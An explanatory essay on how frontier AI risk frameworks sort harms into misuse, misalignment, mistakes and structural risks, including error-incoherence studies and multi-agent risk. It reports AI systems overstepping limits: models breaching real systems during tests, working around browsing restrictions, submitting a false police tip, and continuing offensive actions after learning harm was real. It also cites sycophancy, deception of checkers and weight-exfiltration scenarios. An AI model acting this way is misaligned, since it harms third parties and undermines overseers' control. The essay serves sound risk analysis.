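# AI mistakes and multi-agent structural risks, and how frontier risk frameworks treat them

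## What are frontier risk frameworks, and into what kinds do they sort AI harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm that nobody intends. A system can make an error without any sign that something is wrong. Harm can also arise from interactions among many AI systems, people and institutions, even when each does its job. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules for handling the worst outcomes those models might cause. Most of these rules instead address people who set out to do damage with AI and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

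A frontier risk framework is a developer's published set of rules for finding, assessing and limiting the most severe risks of its most capable ("frontier") models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research nonprofit that introduced the idea that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. The promises were voluntary, but California now requires large developers to write a framework and comply with it.

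### From threat model to release

By METR's count, nine of the twelve companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or examine the model more closely. Strong safeguards cost money and get in the way of useful work, so a developer wants to impose them when a model becomes able to help cause a disaster, and needs a way to tell when that happens.

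The work starts with a threat model, a description of a plausible route from something a model can do to a severe harm. It covers who would act and why, what the model would contribute and how much damage would follow, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research plan for making artificial general intelligence safe. (The term means AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.)

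OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five tests that a capability must pass before the company tracks it closely. The capability must have a plausible causal route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must meet the company's threshold for severity, must have been impossible to cause at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that three areas pass: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A danger that fails a test can be listed as a "research category", for which OpenAI works on better threat models and measurements. How a risk is classified therefore depends heavily on whether it can be measured, as well as on how severe it is.

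The developer derives a threshold from the threat model. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches "High" when it would significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical" when it would open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The equivalent in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a "Critical Capability Level", the minimum set of abilities a model would need to take one of the foreseeable routes to severe harm. Google DeepMind has since added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks it calls significant but not severe.

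The next step is testing, which developers call evaluation. No company can ask an amateur to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so testers use stand-ins, such as a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. They also have to draw out everything the model can do, because a determined attacker would. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which giving a model tools and letting it reason in writing raised its score on a security benchmark by up to twenty times. They also note that a threshold such as "meaningful" help to an amateur is too vague to test until somebody defines "meaningful". And since nobody can run the tests constantly, developers leave a margin and aim to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold.

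If a model crosses the threshold, its developer applies safeguards. Some limit how the model is used, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what people do with it, and restricting access to vetted users. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft, because a thief could easily remove the refusals. At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against severe harm before release. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, and commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

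The last step is the decision to deploy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the result. Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk, because such a model should lack the abilities that a severe outcome requires. That reasoning is sound for harm that depends on a dangerous ability, but it gives no assurance about harm that depends on something else, such as a fact the system did not have.

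OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an assessment led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

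On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model, but that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. It released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

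OpenAI applied its rule about halting development more loosely than the rule was written. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described pausing some training for two weeks and holding its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. It paused partly because of a separate incident, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Constantin quotes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Capability thresholds are reliable only if such estimates are accurate. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework, but in September it still judged Astra by the cyber thresholds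 of April 2025.

OpenAI named two pathways to severe cyber harm that its safeguards for Astra had to cover, which were malicious people using the model and the model itself taking misaligned actions. It did not include honest errors by the model.

### What counts as severe harm

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set this threshold high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms through its other safety work.

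OpenAI wrote a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would meet this legal threshold but fall well short of the company's own.

Shah and colleagues say an incident causes severe harm if it is big enough to "significantly harm humanity", but they give no number. The permanent destruction of humanity obviously counts, while a self-driving car crash does not, even a fatal one, because cars with human drivers crash regularly. They argue that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide where the line falls between these extremes.

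Shah and colleagues recommend managing risks below the bar by releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear. If a risk is above the bar, waiting for the first case of harm is unacceptable, so a developer has to act on forecasts. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis.

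### Four areas of risk

OpenAI's tracked categories are subjects, such as biology or cybersecurity, whereas Shah and colleagues sort harm into four areas by how it comes about.

| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help |
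| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | A system gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it knows they are wrong |
| Mistakes | A short run of outputs causes harm that the system did not know would follow and that nobody intended | The real world is complex | An AI agent running a power grid does not know that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut |
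| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact in a way that causes harm, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and similar forces | AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, and humanity gradually loses control |

"Knowing" has a broad technical sense here that includes biases a system has absorbed in training but could not put into words. The same power cut would count as misalignment if the agent had known that the line's maintenance was overdue and that its developer would not want the line overloaded.

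Structural risk can arise with only one AI system, since people and organisations also count as parties. Harm from AI systems interacting with one another (multi-agent risk) is not structural if repairing one faulty system would have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues grouped together routes to harm that a developer could block by similar means, so their categories depend more on who, if anyone, has bad intent than on whether the damage is biological or digital. A company tries to keep dangerous abilities out of a hostile user's reach. To guard against a hostile AI system, it has to improve the training and then treat the model like an employee it does not trust, with narrow permissions and constant monitoring. Neither approach would have helped much with the power line, where the agent needed better information or a check on its commands before they took effect, which is ordinary safety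 engineering. Structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which no company can create alone.

Sorting harms by subject would hide these differences, because the same cyberattack can begin with a criminal or a misaligned model. OpenAI needed separate defences against each when it prepared Astra for release.

Shah and colleagues' areas group remedies, so an event can fall into several areas or none. They call the areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". In their example, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. This is both misuse and misalignment, and they would apply the remedies for both. A developer who leaves one area out of a safety plan therefore omits its remedies, and any event that involves both that area and another gets only part of the treatment it needs.

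### From two kinds of risk to four

Part of this scheme goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a February 2019 essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. They observed that most people in the field divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, while accidents meant AI systems behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a "structural perspective" on how AI shapes the environment in which people compete and make decisions, and how that environment shapes AI.

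Shah and colleagues cite the essay in their account of structural risks, and Dafoe, who was at Google DeepMind by 2025, is one of their co-authors. Their 2025 paper divides the old category of accidents into misalignment, where a system behaving in unintended ways knows that it is going against its developer's wishes, and mistakes, where it does not. *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the company's announcement of the paper (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), kept the older word and listed the four areas as misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks.

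The role of structure also changed. In 2019 it was a way of looking at risk in general, including risks that first looked like plain accidents or misuse. By 2025 it was one of four areas. This makes the list tidier, but researchers planning their work can set aside a single area much more easily than a way of looking at all of them.

Shah and colleagues declare mistakes and structural risks out of scope, and cover them in about three of the paper's hundred or so pages. They argue that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, and that structural risks tend to need bespoke solutions that are hard for a developer to supply. They list four ways to reduce mistakes: building more capable systems, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions automatically, and releasing it in stages. On structural risks, they note only that better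 alignment techniques would make it easier to carry out whatever solutions others devise.

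## When is a harmful action by an AI system a mistake and not misalignment?

A developer who sets mistakes aside needs a way to recognise them. Shah and colleagues define a mistake by what the system did not know, so the boundary between mistakes and misalignment depends on what it means for software to know something. Asking the system is not enough, because it may be unable to explain what shaped its output, and a hostile system might lie.

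### Causes inside and outside the system

Shah and colleagues instead classify harm by where its cause lies. They call a cause "intrinsic" if the system could in principle predict it, which means it must be present in the system or its training process. Harm counts as misalignment if it has an intrinsic cause that the system's designers would not endorse. It counts as a mistake if it depends on an "extrinsic" cause, which lies in the system's surroundings.

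In their simplest example, an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and has not told the system. An engineer could examine every part of the system and never find the problem, because the system has no information about the funeral. If the user had mentioned the funeral and the system had made the joke anyway, that information would have been inside the system.

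The same reasoning applies when far more is at stake. Suppose a system designs a new compound with destructive properties that neither the system nor anyone else expected. Shah and colleagues compare it to ice-nine, the substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. In "informed oversight", their main approach to misalignment, an overseer finds out everything the system knows about an output and approves the output only if it is acceptable in that light. This would not help here, because the system could answer every question about the compound honestly and the overseer would still approve it.

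Shah and colleagues argue that a developer can assess misalignment by examining the model alone, at least for a given input, but has to know where people will use the system to spot a mistake. In a hospital, for instance, doctors often pass on important information by word of mouth. A system that reads only the digital records can make a bad decision about a patient without any flaw that its developer could have found.

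Some of their other examples fit the test less well. Shah and colleagues say mistakes can arise when an AI system splits a large problem into nested parts, because the process working on one part may lack the constraints that apply to the whole. They compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which senior managers did not take lower-level concerns seriously enough. But in this example the missing fact is inside the system, in the wrong part of it, so the test seems to classify the failure as intrinsic.

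Shah and colleagues' present-day example of a mistake is also awkward. An AI system read a sarcastic suggestion about adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, and passed it on as serious advice. Nobody had withheld information from the system, and most people would have got the joke from the same words, but the system lacked the ability to recognise sarcasm. The paper does say that mistakes come from a lack of "capabilities or information", but a test based on surroundings only deals neatly with a lack of information.

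The same output can therefore also change category as models improve. If a stronger model internally represented the difference between sarcasm and sincere advice but still recommended the glue, the cause of the bad advice would be present in the system, so the advice would count as misalignment. Greater capability thus reduces the number of mistakes both by preventing some and by turning some of the rest into misalignment.

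### How much a system can "know"

Shah and colleagues admit that their notion of knowing is "very expansive". They count a model as knowing about the factor behind a harm if engineers could train a probe, a simple program that reads a fact off the model's internal activity, to detect that factor. They compare such knowledge to a person's unconscious biases.

The notion covers failures that few people would describe as an AI system knowingly doing wrong. One of their examples of misalignment is a system that rejects a disproportionate share of loan applications from minority groups because part of the model changes its evaluation based on the applicant's protected status. Another is a chatbot that flatters its users. In a study they cite, a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion of it 80% of the time, possibly because human raters had rewarded answers that matched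 their own views. They even include a stock-trading system that "honestly" believes its insider trading was legitimate, because its training rewarded profit and punished only detected fraud.

Shah and colleagues' definition of a mistake excludes the loan system's fault, although a bank's engineers would probably call the system a faulty model and look for skewed data. The definition also excludes any other harmful error that engineers could trace to bad training data, a badly chosen reward or a bias in the model's internals. Such errors make up much of what goes wrong with machine learning.

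This weakens the claim that mistakes matter less than misalignment, because the claim depends partly on how "mistake" is defined. Once a developer has moved all those failures out of the category, the remaining mistakes come mostly from missing context or missing ability. Even if these are less dangerous, that doesn't show that AI errors in the ordinary sense are less dangerous, though a reader who sees "mistakes" marked as out of scope could easily conclude that they are.

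The wide definition keeps the loan system's fault in the research plan as misalignment, the area that gets the most attention, where better training data and closer oversight are obvious remedies. But Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside largely because mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering should be able to deal with them. The loan system is not an adversary in any ordinary sense either, so if the argument is good, it also applies to a large part of what they call misalignment. If it does not excuse developers from working on loan bias, it needs more support before it can excuse them from working on mistakes caused by missing context. That support would have to come from evidence on whether such mistakes can be severe, which is a separate question.

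### Claude's unintended actions in 2026

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had been assigned to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. On the police site, which collects information about unsolved murders, it filled in the form to indicate that it might know something about one of them. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

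Anthropic described behaviour of this kind on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind access restrictions, and got around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

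It attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (report quoted in Fortune). This cause is intrinsic because the tendency is a property of the model, and Anthropic responded by changing how it trains Claude. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, these cases are misalignment, even though nobody suggests that Claude wished anyone harm.

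The police tip is harder to classify. The model did not obviously violate a restriction, since it had to perform tasks on web pages and did so. It could tell that it had no information about the murder, so the falsehood had an intrinsic cause. But if its instructions led it to treat a live police site as practice material, it also lacked a fact about its surroundings, and the tip was partly a mistake. The people who set the task also erred by letting a model act on random live pages.

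An earlier set of incidents is a better test of the distinction between mistakes and misalignment. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. On these facts, the incidents look like mistakes, because Claude acted on false information about its environment.

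Anthropic then tested whether better information would change the model's behavior by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and running the model from that point. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, acknowledged that real-world harm was now more likely and still took offensive actions. Anthropic concluded that the models' actions were misaligned, though only within a narrow scope. The models never strayed from the exercises or tried to conceal what they had done, and in some cases they tried to stop.

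A developer can run a practical version of the intrinsic and extrinsic test without a probe by supplying the missing fact and running the system again. If the harm goes away, the lack of that fact caused it. If the harm persists, something in the system contributed. The result can be ambiguous. Mythos 5 had stronger but not conclusive evidence that it was on the real internet, so part of the original gap in its knowledge may have remained.

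The incidents would not have happened without both the faulty connection and the model's willingness to go on. If Anthropic had classified them as mistakes and stopped after repairing the connection, it would have missed that willingness. Checking for it takes a lot of work, and so does finding the cases. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as severe.

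### Erratic and consistent errors

Another way to sort failures is to run a system many times on the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how very capable AI is likely to fail. Such an AI might consistently pursue a goal its makers did not intend, or it might be a "hot mess" whose harmful actions serve no goal.

They borrowed a standard tool from statistics that splits a model's error into two parts:

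error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and varied the randomness in its input and output, such as the worked examples in the prompt. They define "error-incoherence" as the total variance divided by the total error, so it ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent.

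Suppose two models answer the same ten yes-or-no questions many times, and we score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Model A always gets the same two questions wrong and the other eight right. Model B has a one-in-five chance of error on every question. Its average score on each question is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of 1, so its squared bias is 0.04. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16.

| Model | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
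|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always wrong on the same two questions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B: wrong one time in five on every question | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The models would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test, but they need different remedies. Asking Model B each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces its error rate from 20% to about 6%, but doing the same with Model A doesn't reduce its error rate at all.

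Hägele and colleagues scored programming tasks in much the same way, by recording which automatic checks each attempt passed. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities a model gave each option. Bias is then the distance between the correct answer and the model's average probabilities, and variance is the average distance between those average probabilities and the probabilities in a single run. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Two other ways of separating bias from variance gave similar results.

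The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, generally with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real programming problems (SWE-bench) and questions about advanced AI risk. On one of the risk questions, about the model being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

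The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were substantially more incoherent but about equally accurate. I would not read this as proof that length itself is the cause, because a model may reason for longer when it is already unsure.

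When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that the length of reasoning is more a symptom than a cause of incoherence.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

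Averaging several answers helped, as it does with Model B. When o4-mini answered the science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias did not change. But an AI agent acting in the world often cannot average over several attempts, because it cannot undo the first one and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, errors in the everyday sense deserve more attention than Shah and colleagues' plan gives them. However, the evidence comes from tasks with a clear right answer and models that their developers have since replaced. The measure also describes what share of errors are erratic, not how much harm they do. The flattering chatbot was trained towards the wrong objective, and Hägele and colleagues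 themselves warn that in such cases greater capability could make bias the dominant problem.

Variance also does not correspond to mistakes in Shah and colleagues' sense. A power-grid agent without the maintenance record would overload the line on every run, so its error is pure bias, but it is still a mistake. Model B gets each question right four times in five, so it probably represents the right answer internally, and a probe might find it. Its occasional errors would then be intrinsic, and would count as misalignment if they did harm, even though they serve no goal. Repeated runs are a good way to catch erratic behaviour, but they cannot reveal a missing fact, because every run lacks it.

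### Whether a foreseeable error is an accident

Both ways of sorting failures concern the machine, and neither settles whether the people who built or deployed it should have seen the harm coming. Krueger (2023) argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word "accident" hides this question. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) Krueger, an AI safety researcher, expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, and thinks that calling the result an accident absolves them of responsibility. In Krueger's view, good intentions and a failure to predict the particular fault don't excuse companies that should have known better. Krueger also rejects the word "misuse", because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people are willing to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

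Rohin Shah, who later led the 2025 paper, replied that people tend to assign blame for an "accident" when it involves a product. They call the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" was the word that sounded as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

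Shah and Byrnes have the stronger argument about the word, at least in engineering. Krueger's underlying point still holds, though, and applies equally to "mistake". A system can be unaware of a danger that its developer could easily have foreseen. In the power-grid example, someone may have known that the line needed maintenance and failed to give the agent access to the records. The event is a mistake by the system and may also be negligence by its operator, which the intrinsic and extrinsic test does not cover. Seb Farquhar, later one of Shah's co-authors, read Krueger as describing harm that is negligent but unintended, a category between accident and misuse.

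Krueger called Shah's reply a good point, but still worried that calling AI disasters "accidents" may lead people to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

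## What makes a risk structural?

Four years earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had written an essay about the incentives that worried Krueger. They argued that people who sort harm into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, where a person misused the technology or a system went wrong. Policy then concentrates on that step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the guilty. The chain is often much longer, and its earlier steps may offer better chances to prevent the harm.

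Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. This pushed governments towards a general war, even though most of them thought they were defending themselves. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. But if the account is right, the railways helped cause the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

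### How AI and incentives affect each other

AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after a first strike. AI might make data collection and analysis good enough for a state to track and destroy a rival's hidden missiles and submarines. The rival would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost its weapons, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might be fought without any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They see a similar danger in cybersecurity, where AI that helps attackers more than defenders would give states more reason to break into each other's networks in advance.

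In the other direction, existing incentives affect the safety of AI systems. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

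The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later gave a more complicated account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and did not correctly predict Herzberg's path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could not avoid one within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard just to soften a crash, and relied on the human operator to take over, but the operator was streaming a television show.

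The early commentators were therefore partly right about the vision system. But the NTSB found many earlier causes. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely monitored the remaining one, although it had the means. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests, and submitting a safety assessment to federal regulators was voluntary. The NTSB's chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

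A prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was the last link in the chain of events, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLive's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Uber reduced the risk of another crash by changing its operations. It put a second operator back in its cars and monitored operators' attention in real time.

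Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change the incentives of every company at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no authority can do this for rival states. They quote the US defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". If every state reasons this way, each may end up with weapons it would rather nobody had.

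### The counterfactual test

When people attribute a harm to an accident or misuse, they usually identify one party, such as a careless engineer or a criminal, whose better behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective starts with situations where changing one party's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

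Shah and colleagues define structural risks as those where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

The Uber crash does not seem to meet this definition, even though it was Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of incentives leading to an accident. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, so an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash.

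Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the test to ask whether the level of risk would change, while Shah and colleagues use it to ask whether a particular harm would have happened. Replacing Vasquez could have saved Herzberg and still left the chance of a similar crash almost unchanged, because another operator, alone in the car and rarely checked, might well have looked away on another night. A developer who applies the test only to individual incidents will therefore tend to miss structural causes.

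### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how a risk can remain even if any one party improves its behavior. Two developers, A and B, each choose between testing a new model fully and releasing it early. The table lists each outcome's value to A, then to B.

| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by releasing early. Releasing early is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release early and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested.

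Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious accident if either developer releases early, and no chance if both test. The harm falls on other people, so the table does not include it. If A always tests, B still gains by releasing early, so the chance of an accident stays at 10%. A's payoff falls from 2 to 1, while B's rises from 2 to 4. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the risk disappears only if both test.

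A regulator could achieve this by charging each developer a penalty of more than 1 for releasing early. With a penalty of 1.5, early release is worth 2.5 instead of 4 when the other developer tests, and 0.5 instead of 2 when it does not, so testing is better in both cases. But if the regulator can penalise only A, the risk is still 10%.

Making the developers care about an accident may not prevent one, because each will still release early if it expects the other to. Suppose each developer counts an accident as a loss of 20, so a 10% chance of one is an expected loss of 2. A developer that expects its rival to test will now test too, because testing is worth 3 and releasing early is worth only 2 (4 − 2). But if it expects its rival to release early, it faces the 10% risk whatever it does. Testing is then worth −1 and releasing early is worth 0, so it releases early.

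The result also depends on the assumption that a second early release adds no risk. If each early release instead had an independent 10% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident from two releases would be 19%, and reforming one developer would reduce it to 10%. With ten developers, the chance would be about 65%, and reforming one would reduce it only to about 61%. Outside the simplest cases, risks are structural to varying degrees.

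### Fast cascades

In the more detailed part of their paper, Shah and colleagues add a condition about time that the counterfactual test lacks. They say that the cause of a structural harm lasts long enough that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. A mistake, by contrast, comes from a run of outputs so short that the social and technical surroundings stay roughly constant throughout.

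A fast cascade among many AI systems fits neither description. Suppose different companies' systems react to one another within seconds, as trading programs did in the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and removing any one of them would not stop the chain. The harm passes the counterfactual test, so it is structural by the first definition, but people have almost no time to counteract it. It isn't a mistake in the paper's sense either, because no single system's outputs directly cause the harm, and each system's surroundings change as the others react.

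Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are not exhaustive. The gap still matters, because their reasons for setting the two areas aside do not obviously apply to a fast cascade. Safety engineers would not find the danger by testing each system alone, and nobody can create new norms or institutions in the middle of a cascade.

On a more generous reading, the gradual build-up of connected systems causes a cascade, and the final few minutes only trigger it. Similarly, Europe's governments spent decades building the railways that let them mobilise in days. A fast cascade would then be structural, and regulators could limit the connections between systems long before anything goes wrong, but only if somebody notices the build-up and has the authority to act on it.

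Other researchers treat speed as part of what makes a risk structural. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools available to AI agents, describes structural risks that may arise when agents replace people. Agents act faster, without human participation, and often more alike because they had similar training. The study describes these risks as mostly theoretical so far. Its discussion of mistakes and misalignment includes a faulty update that makes agents around the world fail together, presumably because the failure starts with a single fault. The same financial collapse could therefore be classed as a mistake or as a structural risk, depending on whether it began with a faulty update or with many sound systems reacting to one another.

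### Multi-agent, systemic and "multi-multi" risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) excludes risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. It includes cases where one owner deploys all the agents, which may share a goal but choose incompatible ways of pursuing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers organisations that have authority over all the agents in such a system. Such an organisation can redesign the whole system itself, so the risk is multi-agent but not structural. The risk in the game with two developers is structural but need not be multi-agent, because it exists even if their models never interact.

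"Systemic risk" is a more confusing term because it has several meanings. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or harm to things such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread widely along the supply chain. This can include plain misuse, such as a terrorist using an advanced model to spread a disease. The definition excludes a disaster caused by many simple programs, even if that disaster is structural.

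In finance, systemic risk usually means that the failure of one institution spreads to others through the connections between them. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act departs from this meaning by including harm that arises when models interact with society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "systemic" for risks from widespread deployment across society and the economy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses it for threats that no single actor intended and that emerge as AI becomes part of complex global systems. This last meaning is close to that of "structural".

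| Case | Structural? | Multi-agent? | Systemic in the EU sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses one of the most advanced models to spread a disease | No | No | Yes |
| One company's AI agents get in each other's way | No | Yes | Not usually |
| Two developers release advanced models early because neither trusts the other to test | Yes | No | Yes, if the models' advanced abilities could cause widespread harm |
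| Many firms' simple trading programs set off a market crash that no single firm could have stopped | Yes | Yes | No |

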